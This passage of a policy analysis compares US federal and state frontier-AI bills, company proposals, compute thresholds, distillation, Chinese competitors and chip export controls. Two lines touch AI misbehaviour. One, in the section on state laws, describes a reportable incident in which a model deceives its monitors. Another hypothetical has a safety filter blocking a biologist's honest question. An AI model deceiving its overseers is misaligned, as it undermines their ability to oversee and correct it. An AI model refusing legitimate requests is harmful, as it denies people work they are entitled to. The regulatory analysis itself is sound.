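The bill would also let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, so Birch might no longer be able to promise only two weeks of tests. How much this helped would depend on the requirements the department set. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90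 days, renewable only if the Secretary again found the danger imminent.

Co-sponsor Scott Franklin says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to research spending limits the bill to a "handful of companies". The department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If dangerous models became cheaper to train, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover their developers. California has a more flexible review. Its Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, although the legislature would still have to adopt them.

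The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB9925*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

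In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed covering developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if they earn more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Covered developers would test their models, publish the results and regular risk reports, hire independent evaluators and protect their systems from theft. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and increase for repeat offenders.

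OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes a federal law built on the three state laws. It recommends yearly audits and, later, a mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests some models under voluntary agreements, would run the evaluations. It could recommend safeguards but could not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI does not propose a compute figure.

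The OpenAI and Anthropic documents are advice to lawmakers, not bills. The FRONTIER Act includes the yearly audit that OpenAI wanted and a limited version of the blocking power that Anthropic wanted, but not Anthropic's lower threshold. The two companies disagree most on the blocking power. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer that feared losing its lead could release a model despite a worrying evaluation, as long as it published the findings and explained how it had responded.

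On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker proposed SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with the state's attorney general among its sponsors. The bill would require large frontier developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports of how they divide their compute among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. It would also cap the compute used to build more capable systems. California's emergency services office could set limits, require a minimum share for risk reduction, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. The office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

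These are almost the same three uses of compute as in Gan's model, where a minimum share for safety research helped somewhat and a limit on capability research helped far more. SB 27 would allow both the minimum and the limit. None of the other laws or proposals here would routinely limit how fast every large developer goes, although some would let the government stop an individual dangerous model. The legislature has not yet considered SB 27, and the bill's method of measuring compute has weaknesses.

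### What a company-size gate does to fairness

California's legislators wrote that they wanted to track the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A revenue threshold is a simple way to do this, because companies already keep accounts that an outsider can check.

The compute threshold already excludes most small companies. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so 10^26 operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $140 million. Newer chips cost less for the same work, but a company that can train such a model is still not small. The revenue gate therefore mainly exempts developers that have raised a lot of money from investors but earn little from customers.

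Three invented companies show how much a law's coverage depends on its wording. Each has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and offers it in Europe and in all three states. Cedar is a research laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on AI and has earned $30 million in its three-year history. Dogwood spends $1.5 billion a year on AI and earns $300 million a year. Elm is a retailer with $20 billion in annual sales that spends $200 million a year on AI and earns nothing directly from it.

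| Company | EU AI Act | The three state laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Full duties | Basic duties | Basic duties | Full duties |
| Dogwood | Full duties | Basic duties | "Large" tier | Full duties |
| Elm | Full duties | Full duties | Basic duties | Exempt |

If the three models are equally dangerous, only the EU treats the companies equally. The state laws require a framework from the retailer but not from the laboratory that spends ten times as much on AI. The FRONTIER Act fixes this for Dogwood but not for Cedar, because a developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test. Anthropic's version requires passing only one of the two tests, so it covers Cedar as well. It exempts Elm completely, which matters less if companies like Elm are usually behind the frontier but still departs from equal duties for equal risk.

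A competitor like Alder has the most reason to worry about Cedar, which can build an equally capable model without promising any tests and can attract customers quickly once it starts selling. The state gates are based on sales in the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales rose sharply in January would keep its lighter duties until the following January, long enough to release several generations of AI models.

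The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered Cedar. It applied to models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December but negotiated amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

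California's legislators knew that SB 53's threshold might leave out dangerous developers. They wrote into the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law. Waiting to regulate these developers is reasonable if the state can act quickly. California took a year to pass SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024.

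### Three states or one country?

The states share their definitions, so a developer that is "large" in California is also large in New York and Illinois, but its duties vary by state. If a developer discovers that a model has deceived its monitors in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, it must report this to New York and Illinois within three days but has 15 days to report it to California. If lives are in immediate danger, all three states require a report to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours. The California and Illinois laws also protect whistleblowers, while New York's does not. Only the Illinois law requires an outside audit.

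Lawyers disagree about how serious this is. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an "emerging patchwork". *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls it a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will operate in all three states.

For competition between large developers, the second description seems more accurate. Alder and Birch both sell everywhere, so both must report within 72 hours and pay for the Illinois audit. Having three regulators adds paperwork for both companies. Birch would gain an advantage if it could stay out of Illinois and keep most of its customers, but that would be hard for a company that sells a chatbot to the whole country. The bigger danger is that future state laws will conflict, or that one state will impose something costly enough to make leaving that state worthwhile.

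A federal law could prevent this by preempting, or overriding, state laws. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, his administration asked Congress for a light national law that would override state AI laws.

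An early draft from Obernolte and Trahan in June 2026 would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. It used a $500 million revenue threshold, like the state laws. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Another safety group praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed the preemption.

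The July bill is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reports, and its sponsors say it targets the three existing laws. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. OpenAI supports this kind of preemption once a comprehensive federal law is in place. Anthropic would accept it only if the federal law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and the FRONTIER Act, with its higher compute threshold, does not seem to meet that condition.

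CSIS suggests a middle course, in which Congress lets the states experiment and copies what works. The states have already copied each other to some extent. Illinois adopted the audit requirement that legislators in California and New York had removed from their own bills. Preemption would end such experiments in the areas it covers, so a weak federal law would be hard to correct.

If the FRONTIER Act replaced the state laws, it would also change who is covered. Dogwood's duties would increase, Elm's would shrink, and Cedar would keep its basic duties. The act's preemption clause would probably block the monthly reports in SB 27, which are a form of transparency. Whether it would block California's limits on compute is less clear, because the sponsors' summary does not list them among the subjects the federal government would take over.

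## Is training compute still a good test of who needs regulating?

A compute threshold is fair only if developers of equally risky models fall on the same side of it. When the threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy in 2023, training compute was a reasonable guide to how capable a model would be. It is a poorer guide now, because developers can get the same capability with less training compute.

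### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. They defend it because a regulator has to choose which models to examine before anyone knows what those models can do, and a developer can estimate compute in advance. Other measures, such as test results and user numbers, may track risk better, but they aren't available until the model exists. Outsiders such as cloud providers can also check the compute figure without learning how the model works. Cost and capability both rise with compute. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as its training compute grows, a pattern described by "scaling laws".

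Heim and Koessler therefore want to use the threshold as a first filter. A developer above it would notify the regulator and test its model, and the results would help determine which safeguards the law required. Some safeguards could apply from the start as a precaution, as long as the regulator could lift them if they proved unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives compute a similarly limited role, because capability is an imperfect guide to risk and compute is an even less direct one.

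Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without a filter, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that pose no serious danger, and that start-ups could least afford the tests.

A compute threshold that covers a harmless model wastes some money on tests, but one that misses a dangerous model can leave Alder facing an under-regulated competitor. Three trends make such misses more likely.

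### Algorithmic progress

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, which researchers call algorithmic progress. If the requirement falls to a third each year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP needs 10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, a range wide enough to change the conclusion:

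| Rate at which the compute needed falls | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 10 times a year | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |
| 60 times a year | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

At the slowest of these rates, California's threshold would cover a developer that used slightly more than 10^26 FLOP in 2026, but not a rival that built an equally capable model in 2028 with a ninth of the compute. The rival would still be slightly above the EU's threshold. At 60 times a year, it would be far below both thresholds.

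The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which used models from 2012 to 2023 and concentrated on pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. The figure of 60 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which used models from 2023 to 2025 and included later stages of training. For each level of capability, it plotted the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them, and measured how quickly the compute needed fell. The weighted average of these rates was 60 times a year, but the median was 16. Its forecast for the following year was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

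In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho also gives a new best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often keep their training compute secret, so a trend line may be based on only a handful of models, and some trend lines imply absurd rates, such as 30,000 times a year.

Small developers may also benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other important innovations behave like this, much of the measured progress comes from using more compute, and a developer with little compute will gain less. The paper's results imply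 progress of only 2.23 times a year at 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, it would take almost three years to reduce the compute required tenfold. But the paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 is an extrapolation.

The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the newest frontier models easily exceed a fixed threshold. But over time, developers can match the capabilities of older models using less compute than the threshold.

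How much this matters depends on the danger. New abilities will probably appear first in the largest models, so a threshold meant to catch them could rise over time. But the ability to help an amateur build a biological weapon remains just as dangerous when less compute is needed to produce it, so a threshold meant to catch that ability has to fall. Transformer defends thresholds as a way to spot new dangers and leaves the longer-term question open.

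### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from training that another company paid for. The developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the compute used to train the stronger model isn't counted in the new model's total. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and used 3% of the compute.

Savings that large are probably unusual. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but less than tenfold. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill. When the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, into one with 7 billion, the score fell only from 97% to 93% on a mathematics test, but from 72% to 49% on a test of difficult science questions.

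The savings in narrow subjects may matter more to a regulator, because a model that matched the frontier in one dangerous subject could be a serious risk even if it was mediocre at everything else.

Efficiency gains can already put similar models on opposite sides of a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and guesses that OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched on some tests, took 4 × 10^25. If both figures are right, R1 falls below the EU's threshold and o1 falls above it.

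### Compute at the time of use

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and usually do better when they have longer to think. This takes compute every time somebody uses the model, and the thresholds don't count it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that neither the EU AI Act, the rescinded American order nor Britain's emerging voluntary code based any duty on compute at the time of use. The three state laws also count only training compute.

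Ansari suggests that a capability might need 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it can reason for longer or make many attempts. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. But if the trade-off is anywhere near that large, regulators can learn little from training compute about what a customer with a big computing budget could do with the model.

A compute threshold for running models might be practical if the most dangerous uses need a lot of compute. Barnett points out that those uses might then be possible only in large data centres, which are easier to monitor. But the law would have to cover whoever runs the model, often a different company from its developer. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run.

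### Regulating the company instead

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are short-sighted because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but overlooks what thresholds can do as a first filter. Their reply is a good answer to the complaint that compute measures risk badly, but a weaker one to the three trends, because the law may never require anyone to test a dangerous model that the filter misses.

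Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate the company rather than the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The law's duties could then extend to all of the company's risky activities, including work on small models.

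One of their examples is o1-mini, a smaller version of o1. OpenAI almost certainly trained it with less than 10^26 FLOP, but it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Other dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal its research secrets, fail to stop a disloyal employee, or run dozens of small models together as a powerful system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can suddenly become risky if the bank is badly run. A medicine, by contrast, seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate each medicine separately.

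Ball had already criticised compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Some American banking rules depend on a bank's size, and banks generally want to grow. But compute is a cost, so AI developers try to use less of it for the same result whether or not there is a law. Research spending is also a cost, so the objection partly applies to the company-based trigger too.

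Like Anthropic's proposal, a $1 billion spending test would cover Cedar and Dogwood but miss Elm, the retailer. A company knows its budget before it starts training, so it can be fairly sure whether the test will cover it, although the law still has to say which spending counts. The test also needs updating less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their technology. Its main weakness is that it misses companies that copy dangerous capabilities cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for risky systems behind the frontier, beyond heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Developers may also try to stay below a compute or spending threshold, so regulators need the power to check the figures they receive.

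### The exemption in SB 27

California's bill SB 27 combines a spending test with a compute threshold. Its strictest rules would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Starting in April 2027, the bill would cap the share of compute used for such research and impose a waiting period after training, during which a company could sell a new model but not use it to automate AI research. The bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the waiting period.

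Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support SB 27 and advised one of the groups sponsoring it. Their main worry, in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), is that the cap and the waiting period apply only to models above 10^25 FLOP. They think algorithmic progress is probably already fast enough for a new model below that level to beat the older, larger models that have finished their waiting period. If so, companies could automate their research with small models, and the bill would do little to slow them down. The $1 billion test has a similar weakness, because it counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP.

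Whether the waiting period fails in this way depends on its length. Suppose the best model that has finished waiting took 10^26 FLOP to train. With a one-year period, a new model trained on just under 10^25 FLOP can match it if progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 a year, which is Ho's best guess. With a six-month period, the factor would have to be 100 a year. That is higher than any of the main estimates, though it is within MIRI's 80% interval, and distillation might make up some of the difference. A longer waiting period therefore makes the exemption more useful to developers. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising it.

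They also object that the bill counts computing operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Developers with a wider mix of chips have more room to report a low research share. Two companies that use the same share of their computing for research could therefore report different figures, and only one might have to cut back. Independent checks on the reports would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts.

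### Changing the number

The simplest repair is to lower the threshold. Another California bill, AB 1, would cut the state's figure from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This would offset about two years of threefold annual progress, or one year of tenfold progress. But lower thresholds reach smaller developers. If 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, 10^25 costs $14 million and 10^24 only $1.4 million, which many start-ups could afford. A minimum company size could protect smaller developers, but it would also exempt any whose models were dangerous.

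Regular reviews would let the threshold change with the evidence. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend that the EU hold them with advice from expert groups. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, add that lawmakers should be able to replace compute with another measure. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it.

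Reviews of the threshold make planning harder, because a developer may start a long training run under one threshold and finish it under another. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training, and the law could apply the threshold in force on that date. A timetable written into the law, such as cutting the threshold to a third of its level every year, would be more predictable. But it would commit lawmakers to one estimate of progress, when published estimates range from 3 to 60.

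Regulators could also adjust each model's compute for the efficiency of its training methods, which gives "effective compute". Heim and Koessler consider this a better guide to risk but much harder to measure. After two years, the correction would be 9-fold at the lowest rate of progress in the table and 3,600-fold at the highest, so a developer could hardly predict whether the law would apply.

### Deciding which compute counts

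Even a fixed threshold is uncertain if it is unclear what counts toward it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, the production of artificial training data, or learning that continues after release. Each question has several reasonable answers, and states with identical thresholds could choose different ones.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually added only about 1% when they wrote. By mid-2025, industry observers put later training's share of compute at 10% to 20% and expected it to grow. Counting later training can change whether a law applies to a model. A 400-billion-parameter model, for example, crossed California's threshold only because of the compute used for reinforcement learning.

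Under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and those duties cover only the modification (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Any later training by the original developer counts as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

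This rule spares most businesses that adapt a model, but it can treat identical work differently. Suppose two companies each use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model that originally took 4.5 × 10^25. If one knows the original figure, its limit is 1.5 × 10^25 and it has no new duties. If the other does not, its limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 and it becomes a provider. Adding the original compute to the modifier's own would treat the two alike, but it would also cover anyone who made a tiny change to a large model.

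### Testing what models can do

Compute thresholds also tie the law to one way of building AI. CERRE (2025), a think tank that studies European regulation, criticises the AI Act's thresholds as a shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that rules should not depend on the technology a product uses. A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests.

A test based on a model's abilities comes closer to measuring risk, but developers would not know whether they were covered until late in development. Abilities are hardest to judge during training, and experts disagree about which results should cause alarm. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that companies have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under the law.

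Using compute or spending to decide who must test largely removes that problem, because a company above the threshold must test regardless of what it expects to find. The test results can then determine the safeguards, as Heim and Koessler propose. A developer would know before training that it had to test, but it might spend $140 million on a model before learning which safeguards it needed to add.

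## Can the rules reach foreign and open-weight competitors?

A compute or spending threshold applies only to developers the law can reach. If Alder is in California and Birch is in Beijing, a Californian duty to test for two months could cost Alder $320 million and Birch nothing. The strongest objection to a national rule is that it burdens domestic developers but not their foreign rivals, who may produce the riskiest models.

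In the United States the objection is mostly about China. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". OpenAI told the government the same year that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects such statements and calls the policy behind them the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight to stay ahead.

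### How close are the rivals?

Much of the evidence concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because several leading Chinese companies publish theirs. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on an index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

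Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the newsletter Interconnects estimated the lag at three to five months, down from six to nine.

These figures may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder to train for. American companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, as Raschka points out. And an overall score can hide a longer lag in a dangerous skill. In May, Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

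Competition depends most on the models customers can buy today, and the gap between those is small. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the model scored 55 on another widely used index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and cost half as much to use. If Alder's safety filter blocks a biologist's honest question, the biologist can now take it to a competing model.

### The dispute over distillation

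In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of building their models largely by distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on Chinese users, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

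China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said that distillation was common practice worldwide and that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. At talks in July, Chinese officials had been open to acting against intellectual-property theft but had promised nothing concrete, a US official told Reuters, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

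The two sides disagree about whether distillation is fair and how much it matters. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and one American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The second account fits the technical evidence better. Epoch AI estimated that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad abilities severalfold, which still leaves a lot of training to pay for. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for only five or six weeks when Kimi K3 appeared, so its answers probably shaped only the last stages of training. Moonshot may have distilled older models for longer.

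Distillation still makes the safety tax less fair, because Alder pays to develop an ability and build safeguards around it, while a company that copies the ability can leave out the safeguards.

### What China requires of its own developers

Chinese developers must also follow rules. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A provider must stop its service from producing illegal content, correct the model when it does, and report the problem. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, a public chatbot needs official clearance before launch, which none of the three American state laws requires.

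But the Measures mainly regulate content, including political content, which must uphold "core socialist values". They set no compute threshold and do not require tests of whether a model could help build a biological weapon or escape human control. They also exempt developers that don't offer a service to the mainland public, so a company could use a powerful model internally, or offer it only abroad, without having to comply.

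Chinese policymakers have discussed catastrophic risks. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, mentions an official Chinese commitment to set up an AI safety institute and a draft AI law that tied extra scrutiny to training compute. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee revised in 2025, warns about loss of control and about weapons, but it is guidance rather than law.

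For catastrophic risk, a Chinese developer that stays out of Europe looks like an under-regulated competitor. The difference from California is smaller than "under-regulated" suggests, because SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests. A chatbot company that cares mainly about the cost of getting a product approved might find it harder to launch in China than in California.

### Rules tied to sale

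A government can regulate what foreign companies sell in its market. The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Providers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. The Commission can fine a provider and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. Under China's Measures, regulators can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. Aviation and port authorities also apply safety rules to foreign airlines and ships.

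How much this helps Alder depends on how much of the market the rule covers. Suppose Europe is a fifth of the market and both companies must test before selling there. If Alder waits everywhere and Birch waits only in Europe, Alder loses $240 million of sales to Birch, instead of the $300 million it would lose without the rule. If countries with four fifths of the market had the same rule, Alder would lose $60 million.

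Birch would probably comply rather than leave Europe, because a fifth of the market is worth $180 million to it over the six months and the tests cost $20 million. Once Birch has paid for them, Alder's remaining disadvantage is the delay outside Europe. Birch might leave if the tests reveal a fault that is expensive to fix, or if it has few European customers to lose.

A rule that applies to sales doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, which could be the most dangerous kind. A fine is also hard to collect from a company with no assets or future sales in Europe. And because the duties for systemic risk depend on a compute threshold, they probably don't cover a model like DeepSeek's R1, even when Europeans use it.

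### Making chips conditional on oversight

Advanced chips give the United States and a few allies a way to influence developers that sell nothing in the West, because so few companies can make the chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, so the chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material.

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would check whether each country properly regulates frontier AI, and only countries that passed could import the best chips. Within a country, a developer that refused oversight would not be allowed to accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. Belfield would begin with a registry that gives every chip a unique number, then add random audits, and later build features into the chips to help with enforcement.

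Existing American controls have a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, tightens restrictions on companies headquartered in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Whether a company needs a licence depends on where its headquarters is, not on its safety practices. Moonshot could adopt every safeguard Anthropic uses and still need one. The controls may slow Chinese developers down, but they give them no incentive to adopt safeguards.

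To create that reason, Washington would have to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies that accepted oversight. Such an offer seems unlikely, because the bureau restricts the chips out of fear that they could help with weapons and cyberattacks. The sales would also be hard to reverse, since a company that stopped complying would keep the chips it had bought.

Smuggling weakens either kind of control. The new rule requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have gone to China. China is also developing its own chips, and any foreign condition will have less effect as they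 improve.

### Duties on cloud providers

A developer that can't buy chips can rent them in someone else's data centre. The country where the data centre is located can regulate the centre's owner, and the United States also claims control over American chips after export.

The November rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. Data centres must investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers. Those already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media use to recommend products or posts.

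"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. The limit is therefore low enough to catch any serious attempt to rent enough chips in one place for a frontier training run.

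A Chinese developer might instead split its work among several providers and keep its use of each one below the limit. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, but not of unrelated ones. Training a single model across unrelated sites is slow and awkward, but generating training data or running many copies of a finished model is much easier to divide. A customer can also conceal its identity by using a company registered elsewhere, which is why the rule includes questions about indirect ownership.

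Like the controls on buying chips, these duties on cloud providers depend on the customer's nationality. A safety version would require the provider to check that any large customer, foreign or domestic, had notified a regulator of its training run. Belfield suggests regular usage reports from the largest data centres, anonymised to protect customers. But a provider can measure how many chips a customer uses without knowing whether the customer tests its models properly. The duty can help a regulator find large training runs, but someone other than the provider still has to test the models.

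### An agreement between governments

Only an agreement that included China could bind both Alder and a Birch based in Beijing wherever they sold their models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold. Auditors would examine models above the threshold, along with their developers' security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

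The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review use thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, lower than those in American law. At the prices used earlier, a model at 10^21 FLOP costs about $1,400 to train. A low threshold can keep covering capable models for longer as better algorithms reduce the compute they need. But it also covers training runs that fit on a few chips in an office, which foreign inspectors are unlikely to find.

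Each government would worry about the other cheating, so both would need a way to detect it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies could hold back only if they noticed quickly when a rival began to race, and the same applies to countries. Chip registries and data-centre inspections could help with this, so the agreement would depend on some of the same tools as the export controls. It would also have to give countries a reason to join. Belfield proposes offering access to chips, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals used trade restrictions against countries that stayed out.

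Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. So far China and the United States have agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua. A narrower deal might be possible sooner. For example, both countries could agree to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons before a company publishes its weights. Neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons, and testing a model reveals less about a country's secrets than inspecting its data centres.

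### Why open weights are harder to regulate

When a company sells access to a model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, thousands of people may hold copies, and any of them can run the model or pass it on. A regulator can still punish a developer within its reach, but the developer can't recall the copies.

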